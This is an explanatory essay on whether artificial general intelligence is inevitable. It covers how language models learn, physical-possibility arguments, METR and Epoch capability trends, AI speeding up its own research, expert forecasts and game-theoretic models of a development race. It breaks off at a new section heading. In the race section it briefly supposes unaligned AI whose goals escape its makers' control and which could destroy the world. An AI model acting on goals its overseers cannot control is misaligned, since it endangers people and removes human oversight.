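# Is AGI inevitable? The arguments for and against, and the limits of learning by prediction

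## What the claim says, and how language models learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, including forming new explanations. Many people use the term for something weaker, and much of the disagreement over whether AGI is coming stems from that difference. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, traces the phrase to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, who used it in a 1997 paper that was soon forgotten. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase a few years after Gubrud, when he and the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a name for programs that could do more than one task. Several leading AI companies now say AGI is their goal.

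Some of the people who run those companies speak of AGI's arrival as settled. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In remarks that R&D World reported in 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within a couple of years. Others are just as firm in denying it. Dettmers (2025) does so in the title of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are "deeply flawed imitators".

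Amodei's forecast is conditional, although his essay uses the word "inevitable". He writes that if the present rate of improvement continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, and he adds that this rate is not certain to continue. The claim of inevitability therefore depends on a trend, and a reader needs to know exactly what that trend would make inevitable.

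### Three claims in one word

People who call AGI inevitable may mean any of three things, and often mean all of them at once. The first is that AGI is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or mathematics rules it out. The second is that present methods can reach it, meaning that language models will become AGI if they are made larger and trained further. The third is that someone will build it whatever others decide.

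If AGI is reachable with today's methods, or is certain to be built, then it must be possible, but neither of those two claims implies the other. A bridge across the Bering Strait breaks no law of physics, and engineers could perhaps build one with existing methods, yet nobody has to build it. Conversely, someone might build AGI by a method quite unlike today's, even if language models stall.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, argues that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that nothing suggests it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to the summary of his Cambridge talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* reproduces a passage from an earlier essay in which he says that the people who call AGI impossible and the people who call it imminent are both mistaken. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known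 AI researchers, also denies that language models are the way to AGI, and works on a different kind of system at his company AMI Labs. Marcus also doubts the goal, saying, "Maybe we don't need AGI right now."

This difference affects what counts as evidence for each view. Showing that language models fail at some essential task would weaken the case for Brockman's timetable but not for Deutsch's view of the long run. Proving that physics permits AGI would not support the timetable.

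### How the definition changes the answer

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him, as a test, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to be worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and pointed out that the test didn't require the company to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, Kahn reports, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Both statements can be true, because Fridman's test sets a very low bar for AGI.

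He made the claim again in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, who had earlier said he was "70 to 80% there", now said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

More careful people have also concluded that AGI exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time had the most important parts of it. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

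Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use a more demanding standard and still conclude that it does. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at mathematical and scientific olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. They argue that current models meet the first two tiers, and that failing to make a great discovery should not rule out general intelligence in a machine, since it does not rule it out in a person.

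That argument is fair but limited, because it counts only strengths, while other definitions also take weaknesses into account. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, list ten mental faculties, such as memory, learning, attention and social cognition. They count a system as AGI only if it at least matches the median adult in every one, so a model that wins olympiads but cannot retain what it learned last week fails. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led a team, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, that scored models against a well-educated adult in ten domains of cognition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57%. Some forecasters who use a demanding definition think AGI is decades away.

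Economic value is a stranger measure of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its 2023 contract with Microsoft, according to press reports that Kahn cites, defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under the contract's definition, a highly intelligent machine that its owner sold at a loss would not qualify. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that many definitions come from the companies themselves and include features of each company's own best model.

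Tests have not settled the matter. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets out the objection of François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, that most tests measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and his ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to measure that efficiency. The third edition, released in March 2026, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

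What people count as AGI also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini program, thinks that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Vinyals still finds learning from experience and real breakthroughs missing. There is no consensus on whether anyone has achieved AGI yet. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) claimed a consensus that nobody has, a month after *Nature* published Chen and colleagues arguing the opposite.

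A few critics would drop the term "AGI". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans are not truly general either, because evolution specialised us, and that we cannot see our own blind spots. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no single algorithm can be the best at every possible problem. The theorem counts against a machine that is good at everything, but not against a definition of AGI that requires only what people can do, though one could then object that "general" is a poor word for it.

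*AGI is not a milestone* raises a more practical doubt. The explosion of an atomic bomb made it obvious that the weapon existed, but no particular level of AI ability has that kind of significance, and AI's effects depend on how quickly people put it to use. If that is right, AGI could arrive without anyone being able to name the day. This is an objection to treating AGI as an event, and it leaves open whether a machine can do everything a person can, including explain things. Judging that requires knowing how present machines learn.

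### How a model learns to predict the next token

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It begins with a large amount of text, which software cuts into tokens. A token is usually a word or part of one. "Kettle" may be a single token, while a rare surname may take four. The vocabulary is fixed and contains tens of thousands of tokens or more.

The model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Given the words "She put the kettle on the", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. A trained model might give 1/4 to "stove", somewhat less to "hob" and "table", and almost none to "Tuesday".

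Next comes the score. The training text contains a token that actually followed, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −log₂ p(true token)

Suppose the true token was "stove". A probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. Had the model given it 1/2, the cost would have been 1 bit, and certainty would have cost nothing. A probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. (Practitioners mostly use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

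The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about kettles, and training keeps whatever lowers the loss.

Because the loss is logarithmic, a model does best on average when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that after some phrase half of all texts continue with "stove" and half with "hob". A model that gives 1/2 to each has a loss of 1 bit every time. One that gives 3/4 to "stove" and 1/4 to "hob" has a loss of about 0.4 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, an average of 1.2. Even with the right probabilities, some loss remains where the text is truly unpredictable. Grammar and knowledge of the world both help a model match the frequencies, which is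 why Agüera y Arcas regards next-word prediction as a special task, unlike chess. But the model is trained to predict what people wrote, including common errors as well as truths.

To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the calculation again.

### What comes after pretraining

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If you ask it a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, and much of what 2026 systems can do depends on this later training.

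In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, rather than from a true next token. The weights change so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. The score may come from a person's preference, a program that checks an answer, or a set of tests that code must pass. Say a model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 1/4. A common scheme subtracts the average from each score, so the two right attempts get +3/4 and the six wrong ones get −1/4. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values.

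Because the training now favours whatever succeeds, the model's probabilities are no longer forecasts of what a human writer would put next. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change, so the method can only strengthen what the model already sometimes produces. Brockman says that better pretraining speeds up the later learning, because the model starts out making fewer mistakes.

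Developers have used the same method to train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can use the text as scratch paper and do far more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. Developers have also given models tools. The model writes a request to search the web or run a program, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. According to *AGI is not a milestone*, the key innovation in OpenAI's o3 model was reinforcement learning that taught it to search and use tools while reasoning.

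"It only predicts the next word" is accurate about pretraining but leaves out much of how a finished system works. The system still produces one token at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities, but further training has adjusted those probabilities to make it more likely to succeed at tasks. It also relies on some information from outside the model, such as the result of a calculation. This does not refute Marcus's view that sequence prediction is only one of the things a mind does. Reinforcement learning might add something new, or it might mostly bring out what the model had already learned in pretraining.

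### Explaining, and three ways of inferring

Suppose the lights in a kitchen dim at about seven every evening. Expecting them to dim at seven tonight is induction, or generalising from cases. Deduction is deriving what follows from premises. If every lamp on the kitchen circuit dims together, and the hall lamp is on that circuit, then the hall lamp dims too. Abduction is proposing a cause that would explain a fact. Perhaps a neighbour plugs in an electric car at seven and the charger lowers the voltage on a shared line. The proposal may be wrong, but the householder can test it by asking the neighbour to charge at nine.

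Explanatory creativity is the ability to conceive a new account of why something happens, one that is not already stated in what one has learned. A householder who has read that heavy electrical loads dim lights only needs to recall this and see that it fits, but the first person to think of the connection needed explanatory creativity. Deutsch treats this ability as central. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports the view that scientists don't draw their theories out of data. They start from a problem, propose possible answers, and then look for errors in those answers by argument and experiment.

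An AGI could be required to produce new explanations without having to be an Einstein, a demand that Chen and colleagues rightly resist. A mechanic shows this ability in ordinary work by working out a fault that no manual describes. The ability is harder to establish in a language model because the model was trained on so much of what people have written. An explanation that looks new to the examiner may paraphrase an obscure page in the training text, and few examiners can search that text to find out.

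## The argument that AGI is physically possible and that current trends lead to it

Whether a language model can produce new explanations is a question about one kind of machine. The most general argument for AGI starts instead from the brain, a physical object that already produces them. Deutsch put it briefly in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay whose text the Oxford Martin School carries on its website. AGI must be possible, he wrote, because of a property of the laws of physics called the universality of computation. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

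1. The brain is a physical object, and everything it does follows the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any finite physical process as closely as anyone likes.
3. So some program would respond to every situation as a brain would, and a machine running it could do any intellectual task that the brain's owner can.

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A phone with unlimited storage would be slower than a supercomputer but would eventually reach the same answers. Mathematicians had known this about calculations since the 1930s, and in 1985 Deutsch extended the idea to physics. He described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could simulate any finite system that obeys quantum theory. An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, though for some systems the time it needs appears to grow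 exponentially with their size.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or the step from simulation to intelligence, and philosophers have tried all of these. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) answers several of their objections. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes too, since an AGI need not be an ordinary computer. John Searle holds that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which also suits a definition of AGI in terms of tasks. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

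### From possible to probable

Universality shows that a suitable program exists, in roughly the sense that a perfect strategy for chess exists even though nobody knows it. It doesn't show how to build AGI, when it will be built or what it would cost. Deutsch recognised this, and wrote in the same essay that the field had made no progress whatever in its six decades.

Chalmers offers two arguments that go further. His emulation argument adds the premise that people will be able to emulate a brain "before long", by which he means within centuries. The emulation would have to copy the brain's internal processes only closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He extrapolates from scientists' continuing progress in understanding and simulating biological machines, to which he sees no limit.

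The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people could fly.

Both of Chalmers's conclusions hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a general loss of interest or an effective ban. If people lacked the ability to build AGI, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would fail. Without this restriction, the claim would amount to little more than saying that AGI will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers admits that the line is blurred for resource limits, which one could describe as either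 a defeater or a lack of ability.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He further concluded that superintelligence would follow, which the philosopher Prinz (2013) called "likely, but not quite inevitable".

### What evolution's success shows

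The evolutionary argument is that intelligence cannot be terribly hard to produce, because evolution produced it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, all observers with that intelligence would live on planets where it had evolved. We would therefore find that evolution had produced us whether intelligence is easy or almost impossible to evolve.

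How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Your chance of being in one of the first ten rooms is then 1 if the coin landed heads and 1/100 if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Being in one of the first ten rooms is a hundred times as likely under heads,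 so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the evolutionary argument looks very strong. Many more planets would have people like us if intelligence were easy to evolve, and in the example this favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10^1000. But the assumption has a serious drawback, because by the same reasoning anyone who gives some chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are.

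Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to look for evidence in facts that our existence does not guarantee. One such fact is that octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from us, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows also developed these abilities separately. Also, when several very improbable steps all happen to succeed within a limited period, they tend to be spread out over it, so it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Earlier steps could still have depended on luck, since the nervous system that all these animals inherited evolved only once.

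Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection does not cripple the argument. They are more critical of the idea of replaying evolution inside a computer. They estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Skipping evolution's wasted effort might reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, and they had no good basis for choosing between those figures. Evolution therefore gives some reason to think the problem can be solved, but very little indication of how much computation it would take.

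### What the trends measure

The case for AGI within years or a few decades has to be based on measurements of progress. The best-known come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a suite of mostly software tasks and then gives models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

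In January, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours", to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

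The estimate is qualified with "at least" because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR needs both successes and failures to estimate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to one half, and a model that completes most of the longest tasks fails on few of them. Horizons of 20 hours and 60 hours would therefore produce similar results. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite.

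METR published an update on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker performance on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are small, but they come closer to measuring explanatory creativity than coding tasks do, because designing a useful new evaluation requires some idea of what the existing ones miss.

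Equal steps on the chart may also not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked, and the gains since models passed the half-hour mark were more difficult.

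Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Successive leading models have scored 125.8 (GPT-4), 150 (GPT-5) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026). Scores have risen by about 16 points a year since GPT-5, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024. In his November 2026 critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that every five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's stricter 80% horizon. By that rule, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra would mean that horizons grew roughly tenfold in about 13 months.

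Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, was even faster. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, which means it can no longer measure further progress.

### Extending the lines

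Extrapolating these trends to AGI assumes that they will continue and that they measure the right thing. On the first point, the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It reasons that developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of their computing budgets, but that this becomes much harder once it uses a sizable share. The September reading of Epoch's index did not yet show the predicted slowdown.

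The worry about measurement seems to me the more serious of the two, or rather it is the one with more data behind it.

Naam compares the benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, they handled tasks of about 9 minutes at the same success rate. Epoch's index would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

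Part of that gap is expected. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside an AI company. A fixed gap would also matter little to a forecast, because even a hundredfold error is less than seven doublings, which would shift the date by a little over two years at four months per doubling. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. The evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress, but anyone who extends METR's line to real research now has to explain the difference.

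The benchmarks also favour checkable work such as code and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has driven the gains. That training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction. Being able to complete checkable tasks of any length would not by itself amount to AGI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolation could also underestimate progress if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this so far. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown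 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. By simple division, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano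 in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain.

A speed-up of this size would become a self-sustaining loop only if each improvement in the models produced a comparable improvement in their ability to make the next one. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% better than the last, ability doubles in about seven generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, ability levels off about 21% above where it began. A single measurement of faster progress is compatible with either pattern.

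At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. In informal polls, employees reported being around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and individual productivity is a poor measure of how fast a whole company progresses.

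In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same findings as a warning that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, may be less than a year away. METR reported seeing no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

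### Multiplying the steps

A more sceptical way to forecast AGI is to list every step it requires and multiply their probabilities. If ten independent steps are necessary and each has a 90% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so AGI is more likely not to happen even though each step is likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Their target was AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is more demanding than AGI alone because an expensive AGI would not qualify. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms in time, and multiplied this by the chances of the other steps, which included chips becoming cheap enough and war, regulation or pandemics not derailing progress. The product was below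 1%, which they said was much lower than their intuition. They expected substantially higher chances after 2043.

Critics of this method say the steps are correlated. A breakthrough in algorithms would attract money for chips and power stations, so success at one step makes success at the others more likely. If ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, either all succeeded or all failed, the joint probability would be 90% instead of 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. That is the right procedure, but it requires judging what the world would be like after several developments that nobody has seen.

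Many steps also have alternatives, which a list of requirements can easily omit. Ten independent steps at 70% each give a joint chance of about 3%. If each step has a second, independent route that is just as likely to work, its chance rises to 91%, and the joint chance to about 39%. So the method is most useful for identifying the assumptions behind a confident forecast, and the accuracy of its final number is limited by the quality of the list.

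### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May by a standing panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

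The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. People often repeat the 2050 figure without saying that it is conditional. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is rough because the medians summarise different people's answers.

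These forecasters may be too cautious about the near term. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Underestimating progress on a benchmark does not show that they are wrong about 2050, for the reasons Naam gives, but it suggests treating their dates as rough estimates.

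The other 20% includes the chances that AGI arrives after 2100, that a war or a ban stops it, and that it is beyond human engineering. It also includes the chance that AGI exists but half the panel doesn't call it AGI. A forecaster who gives these outcomes a one in five chance cannot also call AGI by 2100 inevitable, but could accept Deutsch's claim, which has no deadline. Even without a deadline, people have to survive and keep trying to build AGI, and the universality of computation doesn't guarantee that they will.

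## The argument that competition will force AGI to be built, and the reply that people can refuse

Even if AGI is possible and within reach of today's engineers, it will never exist if everyone able to build it declines. People who consider AGI inevitable think competition guarantees that someone will build it. Their argument is about rivals and incentives, so benchmark trends can't settle it.

The argument from competition starts with how much AGI could be worth to whoever builds it. Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), argues against building AGI but fairly describes the pressures to build it. Companies see trillions of dollars in a machine that could do almost any job, and governments fear that a rival will get it first. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects AGI to bring a "decisive and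 overwhelming military advantage".

Several developers are close enough to compete for this prize. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. Those behind can also copy the leader's methods. A developer that stops therefore gives up its place without preventing AGI. Suppose twenty organisations could build AGI and each, independently, has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Real decisions would not be independent, since one law or accident could change many of them at once, but the more developers there are, the harder it is to get them all to refuse.

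Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much broader claim when he told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible" (quoted in QOSHE's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, 2025). This is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. A single useful technology that people could build but haven't built would refute Altman's claim. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also objects that such talk credits AI with an agency and momentum that make its present direction look inevitable, and so harder to contest. The competition argument doesn't need determinism, because it explains AGI by the choices people make under pressure. To answer it, a critic has to show that the pressure is weaker than it looks, or that people can change it.

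### Two versions of the race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, does this with simple games. Two developers, here called Alpha and Beta, each decide whether to build. Building subtracts 1 from a developer's payoff. A developer that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. If both build, neither takes anything. Each cell gives Alpha's payoff and then Beta's.

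| | Beta stops | Beta builds |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha stops | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| Alpha builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If Beta stops, Alpha gets 9 by building and 0 by stopping. If Beta builds, Alpha loses 1 by building and 10 by stopping. Building is better for Alpha either way, and Beta is in the same position, so both build and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

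Grace then adds a 50% chance that, if anyone builds, the AI destroys everything and each developer loses 10. Otherwise the first set of rules applies. A lone builder now has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, and loses 1 for the attempt either way, for an average of −1. When both build, each loses an average of 5 to the danger and another 1 for the attempt.

| | Beta stops | Beta builds |
|---|---|---|
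| Alpha stops | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Alpha builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Alpha now does better by stopping if Beta stops (0 against −1) and by building if Beta builds (−6 against −10). The stable outcomes are that both stop or both build, and both developers prefer the outcome where both stop. Only the first table supports the claim that AGI is bound to be built. In the second, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If Alpha gives probability q to Beta stopping, stopping is worth −10(1 − q) on average and building is worth −q − 6(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.8, so Alpha should stop only if it is more than 80% sure that Beta will.

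Verification could provide that confidence. In the second game, neither developer wants to cheat on an agreement to stop, so inspectors only have to reassure each developer that the other is complying.

The first game needs much more from them, because a successful cheat gains 9. Suppose Beta promises to stop for as long as Alpha does, and inspectors have a probability d of catching Alpha early enough for Beta to catch up. The expected gain from cheating is 9(1 − d) − d, which is negative only if d is above 0.9. Alternatively, a government could fine any builder more than 9, which would make stopping the better choice in both columns. Governments can fine their own companies, but nobody can easily fine the United States or China.

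### Which game the developers are in

Which of the two tables applies depends on how likely disaster is and how much the developers mind it. With Grace's payoffs, building is best whatever the other developer does if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each developer does best to match the other. Above 90%, stopping is best whatever the other does. Grace says the numbers are made up, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher she had surveyed gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. That range includes the 8% threshold, so a developer who accepted the estimate could still not know whether it was in a race.

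Developers can also choose how much effort to put into safety. In one of Grace's more detailed models, unaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals its makers have failed to control, has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival puts everything into speed, and half of what you learn about safety helps the rival too. Putting all your effort into safety reduces your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. It is still the better choice in the model, because a rival who wins with half of the safety problem solved is less dangerous than either of you winning with none of it solved. Grace doesn't think much of her models, and other plausible settings favour racing, but the models do show that a rival's decision to race is not by itself a sufficient reason to race.

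Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, denies that there is a coordination problem. He argues that an AI that destroyed the world would kill its makers along with everyone else, and that the benefits of a good one, such as medical breakthroughs, would also spread widely. He thinks developers press ahead because they judge the risks and benefits differently from their critics, and that they would do so even without rivals.

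If Barnett is right, competition doesn't force anyone to build AGI, and evidence of danger could change developers' minds. But a developer who considers only the danger to himself ignores the danger to some eight billion other people, while he gets most of the profits and prestige of being first. He therefore has a reason to take risks that humanity as a whole would decline.

### If one country stops alone

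In the comments on Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argues against an early pause by the United States alone, because it would narrow the American lead and a tighter race would leave everyone less time for safety when the most dangerous systems are near. He supports international agreements in which governments restrain their own companies and assure one another that they are doing so.

Another commenter, Larks, suggests three ways a lone pause could turn out better. The other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the pausing country's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thinks the first two are unlikely and sees some truth in the third, but he still expects the gap to close.

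This disagreement is about whether stopping alone is wise, and neither answer refutes the competition argument. If Larks's first case came true, the second country would be under less pressure but would still build AGI. A pause counts against inevitability only if others join it.

### Technologies that people have declined to build

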